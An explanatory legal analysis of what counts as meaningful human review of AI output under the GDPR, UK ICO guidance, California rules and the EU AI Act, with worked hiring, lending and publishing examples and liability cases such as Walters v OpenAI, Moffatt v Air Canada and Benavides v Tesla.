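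Article 14 tells providers what to build. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
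- stop it safely
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much

The Act calls this last problem automation bias. Laws rarely mention a finding from psychology so directly, and this is the right one to mention. But a provider could probably satisfy the wording with a warning and some training, and training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's faulty advice.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system and are usually the provider's customers. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give those people the support they need. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any logs it generates that are under their control for at least six months.

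Article 14 has a stricter rule for some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an independent check.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), which lists employment and credit assessment among the postponed areas. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the Spanish law firm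 Cuatrecasas, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Until then, an EU employer with a hiring tool has to rely mainly on the GDPR to decide how much review is enough. (Article 50 of the AI Act, on published text, is a separate matter for the next section.)

### The tests side by side

The four standards overlap most on authority and competence, and least on independence and records. The tests in the GDPR column come from the regulators' guidelines, because Article 22 doesn't define human involvement.

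| Test | EU: GDPR guidelines | UK: ICO draft guidance | California: rules | EU: AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can change the decision | Has discretion and authority to change the decision | Can make or change the decision | Can override or reverse the output |
| Competence | Competent to change the decision | Has training on the system's logic, limits and risks | Can interpret and use the output | Has the necessary competence and training |
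| Information | Considers all relevant data | Considers the data and factors behind the decision | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Can interpret the output correctly |
| Timing | Early enough to influence the result | Before the decision applies to the person | Before the decision, by implication | While the system is in use |
| Independence | Actually influences the result | Is active, not just a token gesture | Bases the decision on her own analysis | Knows about automation bias; two people confirm some biometric matches |
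| Records | Impact assessment records the degree of human involvement | Firm records how the person was involved | None in the definition | Deployer keeps system logs for at least six months |

Independence here means the reviewer forms her own view and can act on it without fear. None of the four standards fully covers this. The ICO came closer in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that their employer wouldn't penalise them for overriding the AI.

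### A recruiter who approves a ranked list

Suppose the practice's recruiter opens a ranked list of the 200 applicants. She reads the top 20 applications, chooses six people to interview, then selects the 180 applications she hasn't read and clicks "Reject all".

She passes the tests of authority and timing, because she could have moved anyone up the list before the rejections went out. She may also understand the tool well. But she fails the test of information for the 180 people whose rejections were logged under her name in the same second, because she considered only their rank.

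The ICO considers almost the same case, in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but he only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received solely automated decisions. In another example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can also consult their CVs. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement, even though the tool had already ranked the candidates.

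So in one hiring round, the recruiter decided about the 20 people whose applications she read, and the software decided about the other 180. In the UK, the practice would have to give those 180 people the safeguards or have somebody weigh up each of their applications. In the EU, it would also have to qualify for one of the three exceptions. A large enough employer in California that hired this way would fall under the state's rules, because its recruiter would not have analysed anything about the people she rejected.

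The answer is less clear under the AI Act. If the practice chose a trained recruiter with authority over the list and supported her properly, it has done much of what Article 26 requires for staffing. It might still be in breach if the provider's instructions required it to review every candidate. Its bulk rejection could therefore fail under the GDPR even if its choice of reviewer seems to comply with the AI Act.

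Some employers don't claim to review rejections at all. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

### A loan officer who has never overridden the AI

Suppose a bank's software recommends whether to grant each loan. A loan officer sees the applicant's full file and can overrule the software. She has handled 2,000 applications in a year and agreed with the software's recommendation every time.

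On paper she passes nearly every test. The meaning of her record, like that of any high approval rate, depends on how often the software is wrong. If it makes a mistake in 1% of cases, she would have been given about 20 mistakes, and she missed or accepted them all. At 0.1%, she would have been given about two, with a 14% chance of none at all.

In 2019 the ICO advised firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 requires reviewers to have the power to overrule the software and to use that power when warranted, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

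"When warranted" is the important part. A good reviewer of a good system may have little to change, and forcing her to overrule it now and then would only add mistakes. The bank needs other evidence that she assessed the files, such as:

- notes that mention facts the software didn't use
- requests to applicants for missing documents
- her own provisional decisions from before she saw the recommendation
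- her results in a seeded-error test

The bank should also ask what would have happened if she had disagreed. If every override needs a manager's signature and counts against her bonus, she has the authority to disagree but a strong reason not to. The bank could fix this failure of independence without retraining anyone.

Under the SCHUFA judgment in the EU, a credit agency could be making automated decisions if the bank "draws strongly" on its score, even if the bank's officer reads every file with care. If the software's recommendations rest on that score, the officer's agreement with all 2,000 of them is strong evidence that the bank does draw strongly on it. UK courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after the UK left the EU.

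### A reviewer who sees only rejections

Suppose another bank receives 1,000 loan applications. Its software approves 700 immediately and sends the other 300 to a reviewer as proposed rejections. She reads each file and approves 30 of the 300.

This can be very good review for the 300. The reviewer spends her time on the people with the most to lose, unlike the recruiter, who reads only the best applications. The 30 reversals show that the reviewer uses her authority.

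The 700 approvals are still solely automated, and each has legal effects because it creates a loan contract. The ICO gives both approving and refusing a public benefit as examples of decisions with a legal effect, and California's rules cover both providing and denying a loan. UK law enforcement is an exception, where only decisions with adverse effects count as significant under the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

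An approved applicant could have received a loan she can't afford or a worse interest rate than she deserved, but a reviewer who sees only rejected applications would never see that mistake. The reviewer also can't compare approved applicants with rejected ones, so she may not notice if the software approves men with the same income and debts as women it rejects.

The timing of the review can determine whether the rules apply. If the bank sends out the 300 rejections and the reviewer looks only when an applicant objects, she plays no part in the original decisions. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this human intervention and warns firms not to confuse it with human involvement. Intervention is a safeguard that people can request after an automated decision, while involvement happens during the decision and can mean the rules don't apply. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's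 software sets credit limits and nobody reviews a case unless the customer challenges it. The ICO concludes that those decisions have no meaningful human involvement.

### Powers without results

Most of these tests describe what the reviewer is able to do. A firm can show her authority with a job description, her competence with a training certificate, and her access to information with a screenshot. California's rules and the ICO's draft also require her to examine each case, which is harder to fake. But none of the four standards requires a firm to measure how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch.

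A reviewer could therefore pass all six tests, reading every file before the decision with full authority and excellent training, and still correct only a third of the software's mistakes. The law would treat her decisions as human ones, so applicants would lose the protections against automated decisions and get only a weak check in return.

There is a reasonable case for testing a reviewer's powers. A regulator can check them before anyone suffers harm, and a reviewer who lacks them can't help. Results are also hard to judge in some areas. If an employer rejects 194 applicants for one job, nobody finds out which of them would have been good at it. A bank at least learns whether the people it approved for loans repaid them.

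None of the standards sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of overrides, and the ICO's draft guidance doesn't explain why. There are a few likely reasons. A lateness warning takes less time to check than a mortgage application, so a single minimum time would be too short for some decisions and pointless for others. Reviewers could also meet it by leaving a file open without reading it. A quota for overrides would be worse, because staff would have to reverse correct decisions whenever the software made few mistakes.

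These are good arguments against a single number for everyone, but not against requiring a firm to measure its own reviewers. A bank could run a seeded-error test on the loan officer and show the results to a regulator who asks whether her involvement is meaningful. If she stopped 18 out of 20 seeded errors, that would be far better evidence about her 2,000 agreements than her job description is.

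## Checking the rules on published text

Laws on automated decisions seldom apply to published text, because most articles, posts and ads involve no decision about a particular person. If the dental practice's queue publishes an expired whitening offer, for example, patients may turn up expecting a discount, but nobody has made a decision about any of them. The EU AI Act has a separate rule on reviewing published text, and private contracts contain others, such as a distributor's terms for publishers or an employer's agreement with a union.

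### Review or label: Article 50(4)

Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers text that a deployer generates or alters with AI and publishes "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The deployer must tell readers about the AI's role unless it meets two conditions. Somebody must have reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher can therefore skip the review if it adds a label. Some police uses require neither the label nor the review.

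The same article requires labels on deepfakes, meaning AI images, audio and video that people could mistake for genuine ones. Human review can exempt published text from labelling, but a deepfake photo used alongside it still needs a label.

The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems but not the labelling duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). For text, the duty depends on the date of publication, as the law firm Reed Smith explains. An article generated in July and published from a queue in August needs a label unless it qualifies for the exception.

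The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower amount applies, so a dental practice with a turnover of €800,000 could be fined at most €24,000.

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) counts text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, so an internal memo doesn't qualify. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, public health, consumer safety, and economic or scientific developments that people might debate. The Commission's examples include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision and a lifestyle article on how diets affect a disease.

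Most of the dental practice's posts fall outside the rule. The Commission excludes the text of ads and product descriptions, as long as they make no claims about topics like health, consumer safety or sustainability. A post about a whitening discount therefore needs neither review nor a label, even if the price is wrong. The post that calls a treatment safe during pregnancy probably needs either review or a label, because it informs the public about health.

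### What the Commission counts as review

The Commission defines human review as "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. These reviewers must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance.

The Commission also lists what doesn't count:

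- spelling and grammar checks
- an editorial policy that merely exists
- automated review
- "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement"

This definition is much more demanding than a typical human review clause, and it describes rubber-stamping almost exactly. It sets no minimum review time, but the requirement to check facts implies one, and the marketing agency's ten seconds per post would fall far short.

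Editorial responsibility is easier to arrange. A person or company must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and their contact details should be easy to find, for example in a website's terms. Riseo's terms, which make the customer "the publisher of all content", may help to show who is responsible, but they don't show that anyone reviewed the content, which the exception also requires.

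### A scheduled, bulk-approved post

Suppose the practice is in the EU, and one of its thirty posts for November advises parents on how much fluoride toothpaste to give a toddler. This is public health advice, so the post is probably in scope. The practice accepts editorial responsibility and publishes its contact details. Whether the post can go out without a label then depends on what people did before the queue released it:

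| Before publication | Can the practice omit the label? |
|---|---|
| The office manager clicks "Approve All" without opening the post | No, her approval is cursory |
| She reads it and corrects the spelling | No, she hasn't checked the substance |
| A second AI checks the facts and she clicks "Approve" | No, automated review doesn't count |
| She checks the amount against an official leaflet | Uncertain, because she may lack the relevant knowledge |
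| A dentist checks the advice, then approves all thirty posts with one click | Yes |
| The dentist does the same, but the AI then rewrites the advice in the queue | No, unless someone reviews the new version |

The exception can still apply to posts that are scheduled or approved in bulk. The dentist can examine a post on Friday, approve it with one click, and let the queue publish it two weeks later. But the practice would need evidence of her review beyond the approval log.

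The last row follows from the Commission's rule that any substantive AI change after review voids the exception. This rule is close to the same-version test but covers only changes by AI. A colleague who rewrote the advice by hand could introduce the same mistake without voiding the exception.

The Commission calls its guidelines "a first interpretation", and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently. For now, a publisher that relies on a click alone is taking a considerable risk, and could label the post instead. The label has to be clear when a reader first sees the text, so a line in the website's terms isn't enough.

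### Records the code doesn't require

On 10 June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how deployers can show they comply. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. Signing the code doesn't prove compliance, but regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it and may take this into account when setting fines. Deployers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures comply and may face more requests for information.

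Signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must name whoever holds editorial responsibility, with their role and contact details, and give an overview of the firm's procedures and staff for review. It doesn't have to include a record of each review.

The first draft would have required more of deployers relying on the exception. They would have needed logs that identified the human reviewer and the date of approval, according to Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025), and a reference to the final version of the text, according to the Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists' *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026). Together, these details would have documented a specific approval of each text.

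The two unions opposed the requirement. They argued that it would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions, and that the press already works under legal and ethical rules that make editors responsible. This objection is serious for newspapers but much weaker for a marketing agency that publishes health advice for clients, since the agency may have no editor and no press code. The final code could have kept the records for firms like that, but it dropped them for everyone and also let media companies rely on their existing procedures.

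As a result, a firm can follow the code and still be unable to show that anyone read a particular article. But if its overview of staff lists one part-time reviewer and its website publishes as many articles in a day as Quartz did, a regulator can work out how little time there was for each. That would be a good reason to ask for more evidence, and the code allows firms to keep further records voluntarily.

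The European Media Freedom Act gives media companies another reason to say that they review AI text. Under the Act, they can get extra protection when a very large platform wants to suspend or restrict their content. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, to qualify they must declare, among other things, that they don't supply AI-generated content without human review or editorial control.

### MSN's rule and the single click

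Companies that distribute publishers' work can also set review rules. MSN, Microsoft's news site, carries articles from partner publishers. The *MSN AI content policy* bans unreviewed AI-generated content, with "very limited exceptions", and requires every partner to guarantee by contract that it won't supply any. The policy allows AI-assisted content, which a person has reviewed or otherwise helped to make.

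The policy uses its own text to explain the difference. The text would be unreviewed if it had been generated from a single prompt and published with no further work, and AI-assisted if a person had "reviewed, approved, and/or edited" the result.

Because Microsoft's example uses "or", approval is enough by itself. Suppose an editor at a small news site clicks "Approve" on fifty AI-written articles without opening them. Under a literal reading of the example, all fifty count as AI-assisted, but the European Commission would treat the clicks as cursory approval.

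Other parts of the policy are stricter. Partners must include "material human intervention, such as oversight and editing", and prepare AI content with the same care as their other content. But Microsoft defines material intervention as people providing "input or feedback", which a click might satisfy too. The editor could plausibly argue that she had kept the guarantee, though Microsoft probably didn't intend to allow that argument.

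Microsoft can interpret its own rule more strictly. It may demote or remove content it suspects is unreviewed, and suspend or terminate the partner. A model developer can also close the account of a customer it catches skipping review, but MSN controls the page where the article appears.

Microsoft, like a model developer, can't see whether anyone read the text before it was published. Obvious errors may raise suspicion, but a fluent article with a wrong date probably won't. Readers may not be able to tell either, because Microsoft recommends disclosing AI assistance but didn't require it when it wrote the policy.

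### The Politico arbitration

The news organisation Politico lost an arbitration case over its promise of human oversight of AI. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two relevant parts of the first union contract, which journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified in 2024. Politico had to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering also had to follow Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight.

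That summer Politico used AI to publish "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its website, and did so again for the vice-presidential debate. The union alleged that one summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase the newsroom's stylebook barred, and that the tool misattributed political actions. According to Talking Biz News, the union also complained that Politico quietly removed such errors instead of following its normal correction process.

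The second tool, Capitol AI Report-Builder, launched in March 2025, according to TokenRing (2025). It wrote 500-word policy reports for subscribers to Politico Pro, the company's professional service. The reports had headlines and cited the journalists' articles.

The union had first filed grievances in August 2024, and when management didn't resolve the dispute, it went to arbitration. The hearings took place in July 2025. On 26 November the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both tools. By the union's account, he found that:

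- Live Summaries appeared in prominent places on the homepage without human editing, and outside the system Politico normally used for its content.
- Report-Builder published reports without any editorial review, despite "glaring errors" and misinterpretations.
- Politico gave the union neither the notice nor the chance to bargain that the contract required for either tool.

These findings come from the union, which won the dispute. Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, also attributes them to the union.

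Accounts of Politico's defence are less detailed. According to TokenRing, management argued that the summaries weren't "newsgathering", so the oversight requirement didn't apply. AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, reports that Politico also said its product teams were outside the newsroom and that engineers' oversight ensured quality. In another article, AI CERTs says Politico called the products experimental and separate from its normal news workflows.

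The arbitrator reportedly said that summarising live events is newsgathering, whichever department runs the software. The opposing argument has some basis, since many people would use the word for interviewing a source or requesting a document, but not for summarising a speech that anyone can watch.

Politico would have had a much better case that Live Summaries fell outside the clause if its contract had defined newsgathering as narrowly as a draft contract at the *Idaho Statesman*, a McClatchy newspaper. Columbia Journalism Review describes the draft as barring generative AI from newsgathering, defined as "activities such as interviewing sources and submitting public records requests".

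After the ruling, the two sides negotiated for months over a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

### Why Politico's promise had force

The journalists' union could enforce the promise that Politico's management made. It represented people with a direct interest in the errors, since Report-Builder was citing their work, and it had lawyers and a procedure that ended in a binding ruling. With an ordinary human review clause, the customer makes the promise to a provider, which may lose nothing when the customer publishes a post without reading it, and readers can't enforce the promise.

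The union could also easily prove that there was no reviewer, because both tools published without an editor. It didn't have to time anybody or plant errors in a queue. The result might have been different if Politico had told an editor to click "Approve" on each summary. The union would then have had to show that the click wasn't oversight, perhaps from the time the editor spent or the errors she let through. The case shows that such a clause can work when nobody reviews the text, but it didn't test whether the clause works when an editor approves text without checking it.

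The oversight requirement alone doesn't explain why the tools closed. Politico had also failed to give notice and bargain, which would have broken the contract even if an editor had checked every word. The tools closed through a negotiated settlement, so it isn't clear how much each breach contributed.

The remedy was also slow, as the ruling came 15 months after the first grievance, long after anyone needed a summary of the convention. Few workers could start such a case, and the dental practice's office manager is unlikely to have a contract like Politico's. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the US workforce has no union representation, though the NewsGuild's president told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions.

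Article 50(4) gives outsiders less power than the union had under Politico's contract. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a regulator, but a publisher can comply by labelling the text instead of reviewing it, which Politico's contract didn't allow. A breach is also harder to prove, because a reader who complains about an unlabelled article sees only the article, while Politico's journalists worked for the company and knew its editing system.

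## Working out who bears the loss when review fails

A regulator can fine a publisher for skipping review, but the fine doesn't compensate anyone harmed. If the dental practice's queue publishes something false, anyone who loses money or gets hurt as a result bears the loss unless they can recover it from the practice, the vendor of its marketing tool, or the developer of the model behind the tool. Human review clauses affect which of them pays.

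### The liability-shifting argument

The case against these clauses has four premises:

1. The clause makes the customer responsible for checking the output.
2. The product makes it unlikely that the customer will check.
3. The provider profits from the lack of checking.
4. The provider can foresee it.

The conclusion is that the clause moves blame to the customer without reducing harm.

Much of the thinking behind this comes from research on other kinds of automation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they could hardly control. This protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers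 who work in business, puts it. It can happen by accident or on purpose.

One of Elish's cases was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also left them badly prepared.

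The marketing agency's account manager, who has ten seconds to review each post, is in a similar position. If a false claim gets through, her name is beside it in the log. The idea fits the dental practice's owner less well if she turned on auto-approval herself, because she controlled that decision.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, which helps vendors and agencies avoid accountability. Green studied government algorithms, which affect people who can't go elsewhere, whereas a dental practice can cancel its subscription to an AI product. His critique has not changed the usual response, though. Spatola (May 2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With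 Humans in the Loop*, wrote that keeping a human in the loop was quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to fix something an algorithm does badly, without asking whether the two will work well together. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system and to decide what the person is there for. Possible roles include catching errors and being accountable, and a person can fill the second without ever catching an error.

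The article *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability distance the companies that create AI products from the harm those products cause, and make injured people less likely to recover anything.

### Do the premises hold?

Customers accept responsibility in their contracts, as Riseo's do even when they use its autopilot. But these contracts are between the vendor and its customers, and a court may assign responsibility differently when someone outside the contract sues.

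The premise that the product makes checking unlikely is weak for Metricool, which holds a post until somebody approves it, although the approver may still not read the post. The premise is much stronger for Postly's Auto-Post mode, in which customers see articles only after publication.

The evidence that vendors profit from customers not checking posts is mostly indirect. Vendors advertise saved time, and customers would lose much of it if they read every post. But a vendor also loses customers when its tool embarrasses them, and none of these vendors has published figures showing how much of its revenue depends on unread posts. It's safer to say that vendors profit from selling convenience, which includes skipping review.

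Foreseeability is the easiest premise to support. Postly, for example, warns its customers that models invent facts. A vendor can also foresee errors that seem like bad luck to each customer. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 customers with 30 posts a month each, and 1% of posts are faulty. Each customer seldom gets a faulty post, but the vendor's tool produces 3,000 a month. If a quarter of customers use autopilot, about 750 of those go out unread. The vendor can predict that rough number even though it can't tell which posts will be faulty.

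Even if all four premises are true, "without reducing harm" is too strong. Poor review still stops some errors, as it did in the patient-message experiment, and some customers read more carefully because they are liable. The conclusion fits best when the product publishes unread posts and the customer's liability stays the same either way. For a tool that holds every post for review, the clause may well reduce harm, and how much depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

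### Who can prevent the mistake most cheaply?

Providers can reasonably reply that the customer knows the facts, can check them easily, and chose the settings. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. When the error is a wrong price, that is usually the customer.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the practice's office manager earns $40 an hour and takes 45 seconds to check a post, so each check costs 50 cents. If 1% of posts are faulty, she catches 60% of the faults, and each fault would cost $300 on average, a check prevents an average of $1.80 of harm, which is well worth the cost. A vendor's employee would have to contact the practice to find out the right price. If that takes five minutes at the same wage, the check costs $3.33 but prevents an average of only $3 of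 harm, even if the employee catches every fault.

But to prevent the harm, somebody has to know that the discount has ended, and the tool has to hold the post until that person has looked at it. The practice is better placed to know about the discount, but it can't add a hold to a product that doesn't offer one. The vendor can provide the hold for all its customers by changing one default. So the cost argument supports making customers check prices, but it doesn't justify a default that publishes the post before they have done so.

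The argument that the customer chose the setting is also stronger in some cases than in others. Riseo's customers have to opt in to autopilot repeatedly, so they can hardly say they didn't know about it. REI, by its own account, never chose the tool that altered its bicycle ad. A patient or rival business harmed by a post had no say in the use of autopilot, even if the customer chose it freely.

### What a clause can and can't do in law

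A clause requiring human review can defeat a customer's claim against the provider. In many claims over false statements, the claimant must show that she reasonably relied on the statement. If the practice sues its vendor over losses from a wrong price, the vendor will point out that the practice had agreed to check prices before publishing them. A court could well find that it was unreasonable for the practice to rely on a draft it had not read.

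A clause can also support an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If an outsider sues the vendor over a post, the practice may have to pay the vendor's damages and legal fees. But the vendor can recover only as much as the practice can pay, and courts in some countries can refuse to enforce unfair terms, especially against consumers.

A provider can suspend an account over a breach of the clause, often without having to prove that anyone was harmed. Suspension may protect future readers, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has already lost money.

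A contract clause usually can't bind people who never agreed to it. A patient who reads a post has not accepted the vendor's terms, so the vendor can't use them to argue that she gave up her claim. She still needs her own legal grounds, such as negligence, defamation or product liability.

The clause might even help her as evidence. A practice that promised to read every post and then read none looks careless. The clause also suggests that the vendor knew its output needed checking, which could count against it because it also sold a way to skip the check.

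### Walters v. OpenAI: a warned reader who checked

Warnings about accuracy helped the provider win in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT eventually invented a summary that linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

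On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes its reasoning at length. The court gave three grounds, each of them enough to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's cutoff date.
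- Walters could not show fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and the court refused to treat a company as negligent merely because it knows its model can make mistakes. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth.
- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

OpenAI's terms tell users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy", notes AEI, an American think tank. AEI thinks the outcome of Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI gives AI companies a reason to be open about their products' faults. Walters had compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she isn't sure a story is true and then tells it anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He argued that libel law would be very different if enough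 disclaimers could defeat a claim. Goldman considers the lawsuit terrible, but he too points out that such cases would be pointless if disclaimers always worked.

Human review worked in this case. Riehl doubted the summary, and within 90 minutes he knew it was false. He didn't present it to the public as fact, so the court had to consider only one reader, who had been given ample warning and had checked the summary.

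If he had published the accusation without reading it, his readers would have seen none of OpenAI's warnings. Tedone expects the real test to come from cases where people rely on false output more heavily or spread it more widely. She also thinks that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that users doubt a chatbot. A state trial court made the decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

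### Moffatt v. Air Canada: the company answers for its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. While booking flights to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date of their ticket, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

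In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had breached its duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.

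Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and that the airline had not explained why they should have to "double-check" one against the other.

Like the dental practice, Air Canada was the company using the AI. A practice that publishes a wrong price therefore probably can't defend itself by saying the tool wrote it or the price list elsewhere on its website was right. The case also shows why the warnings in *Walters* might not help a business much with its own readers. Unlike Riehl, who had plenty of reasons to doubt ChatGPT, Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada.

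The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Its decision doesn't bind courts, and the tribunal didn't decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on its terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

### Lawyers who didn't check their citations

Lawyers have a duty to check what they file, and courts enforce it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge saw nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also took into account that the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Courts in several countries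 have since sanctioned other lawyers for similar mistakes.

This duty doesn't come from a provider's terms, and it is easier to enforce than a human review clause. A named lawyer signs the document, the opponent has a strong incentive to look up the citations, and the judge can punish the lawyer without a new lawsuit. The dental practice has no opponent checking its posts. Even so, lawyers keep filing invented citations, so personal liability doesn't make everyone check.

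### Benavides v. Tesla: supervision and design

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

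Tesla told drivers to pay attention and stay ready to take over, but the plaintiffs argued that its design and marketing encouraged drivers not to. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video of a car driving itself. The video presented human review as nominal, stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

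Tesla had a serious defence because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he knew he was supposed to watch the road. In August 2025 the jury put most of the responsibility on him but assigned 33% to Tesla, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million.

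In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Chamber asked that court to reject a duty to add safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough to justify the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applied that cap to the $43 million, Tesla would still owe about $172 million in total.

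A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March, though its sponsor can refile it next session, according to Electrek.

### Why a warning may not excuse a design

The jury's split shows that a user and a designer can both be at fault. McGee had a duty to supervise the car and bore most of the responsibility because he neglected it, but Tesla still had its own duty to design a reasonably safe car.

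Suppose a factory press can crush a worker's hand. The manufacturer could print "keep hands clear" on it or fit a guard that stops the press when a hand is in the way. Workers will get tired and distracted over thousands of repetitions. A printed warning can't prevent that, but the guard still protects them when it happens. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, which US courts often consult, therefore says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

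The preamble to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), similarly states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration.

The argument is even stronger when the person at risk never sees the warning. Benavides hadn't read the car's manual, and a dental patient hasn't read the terms of a marketing tool.

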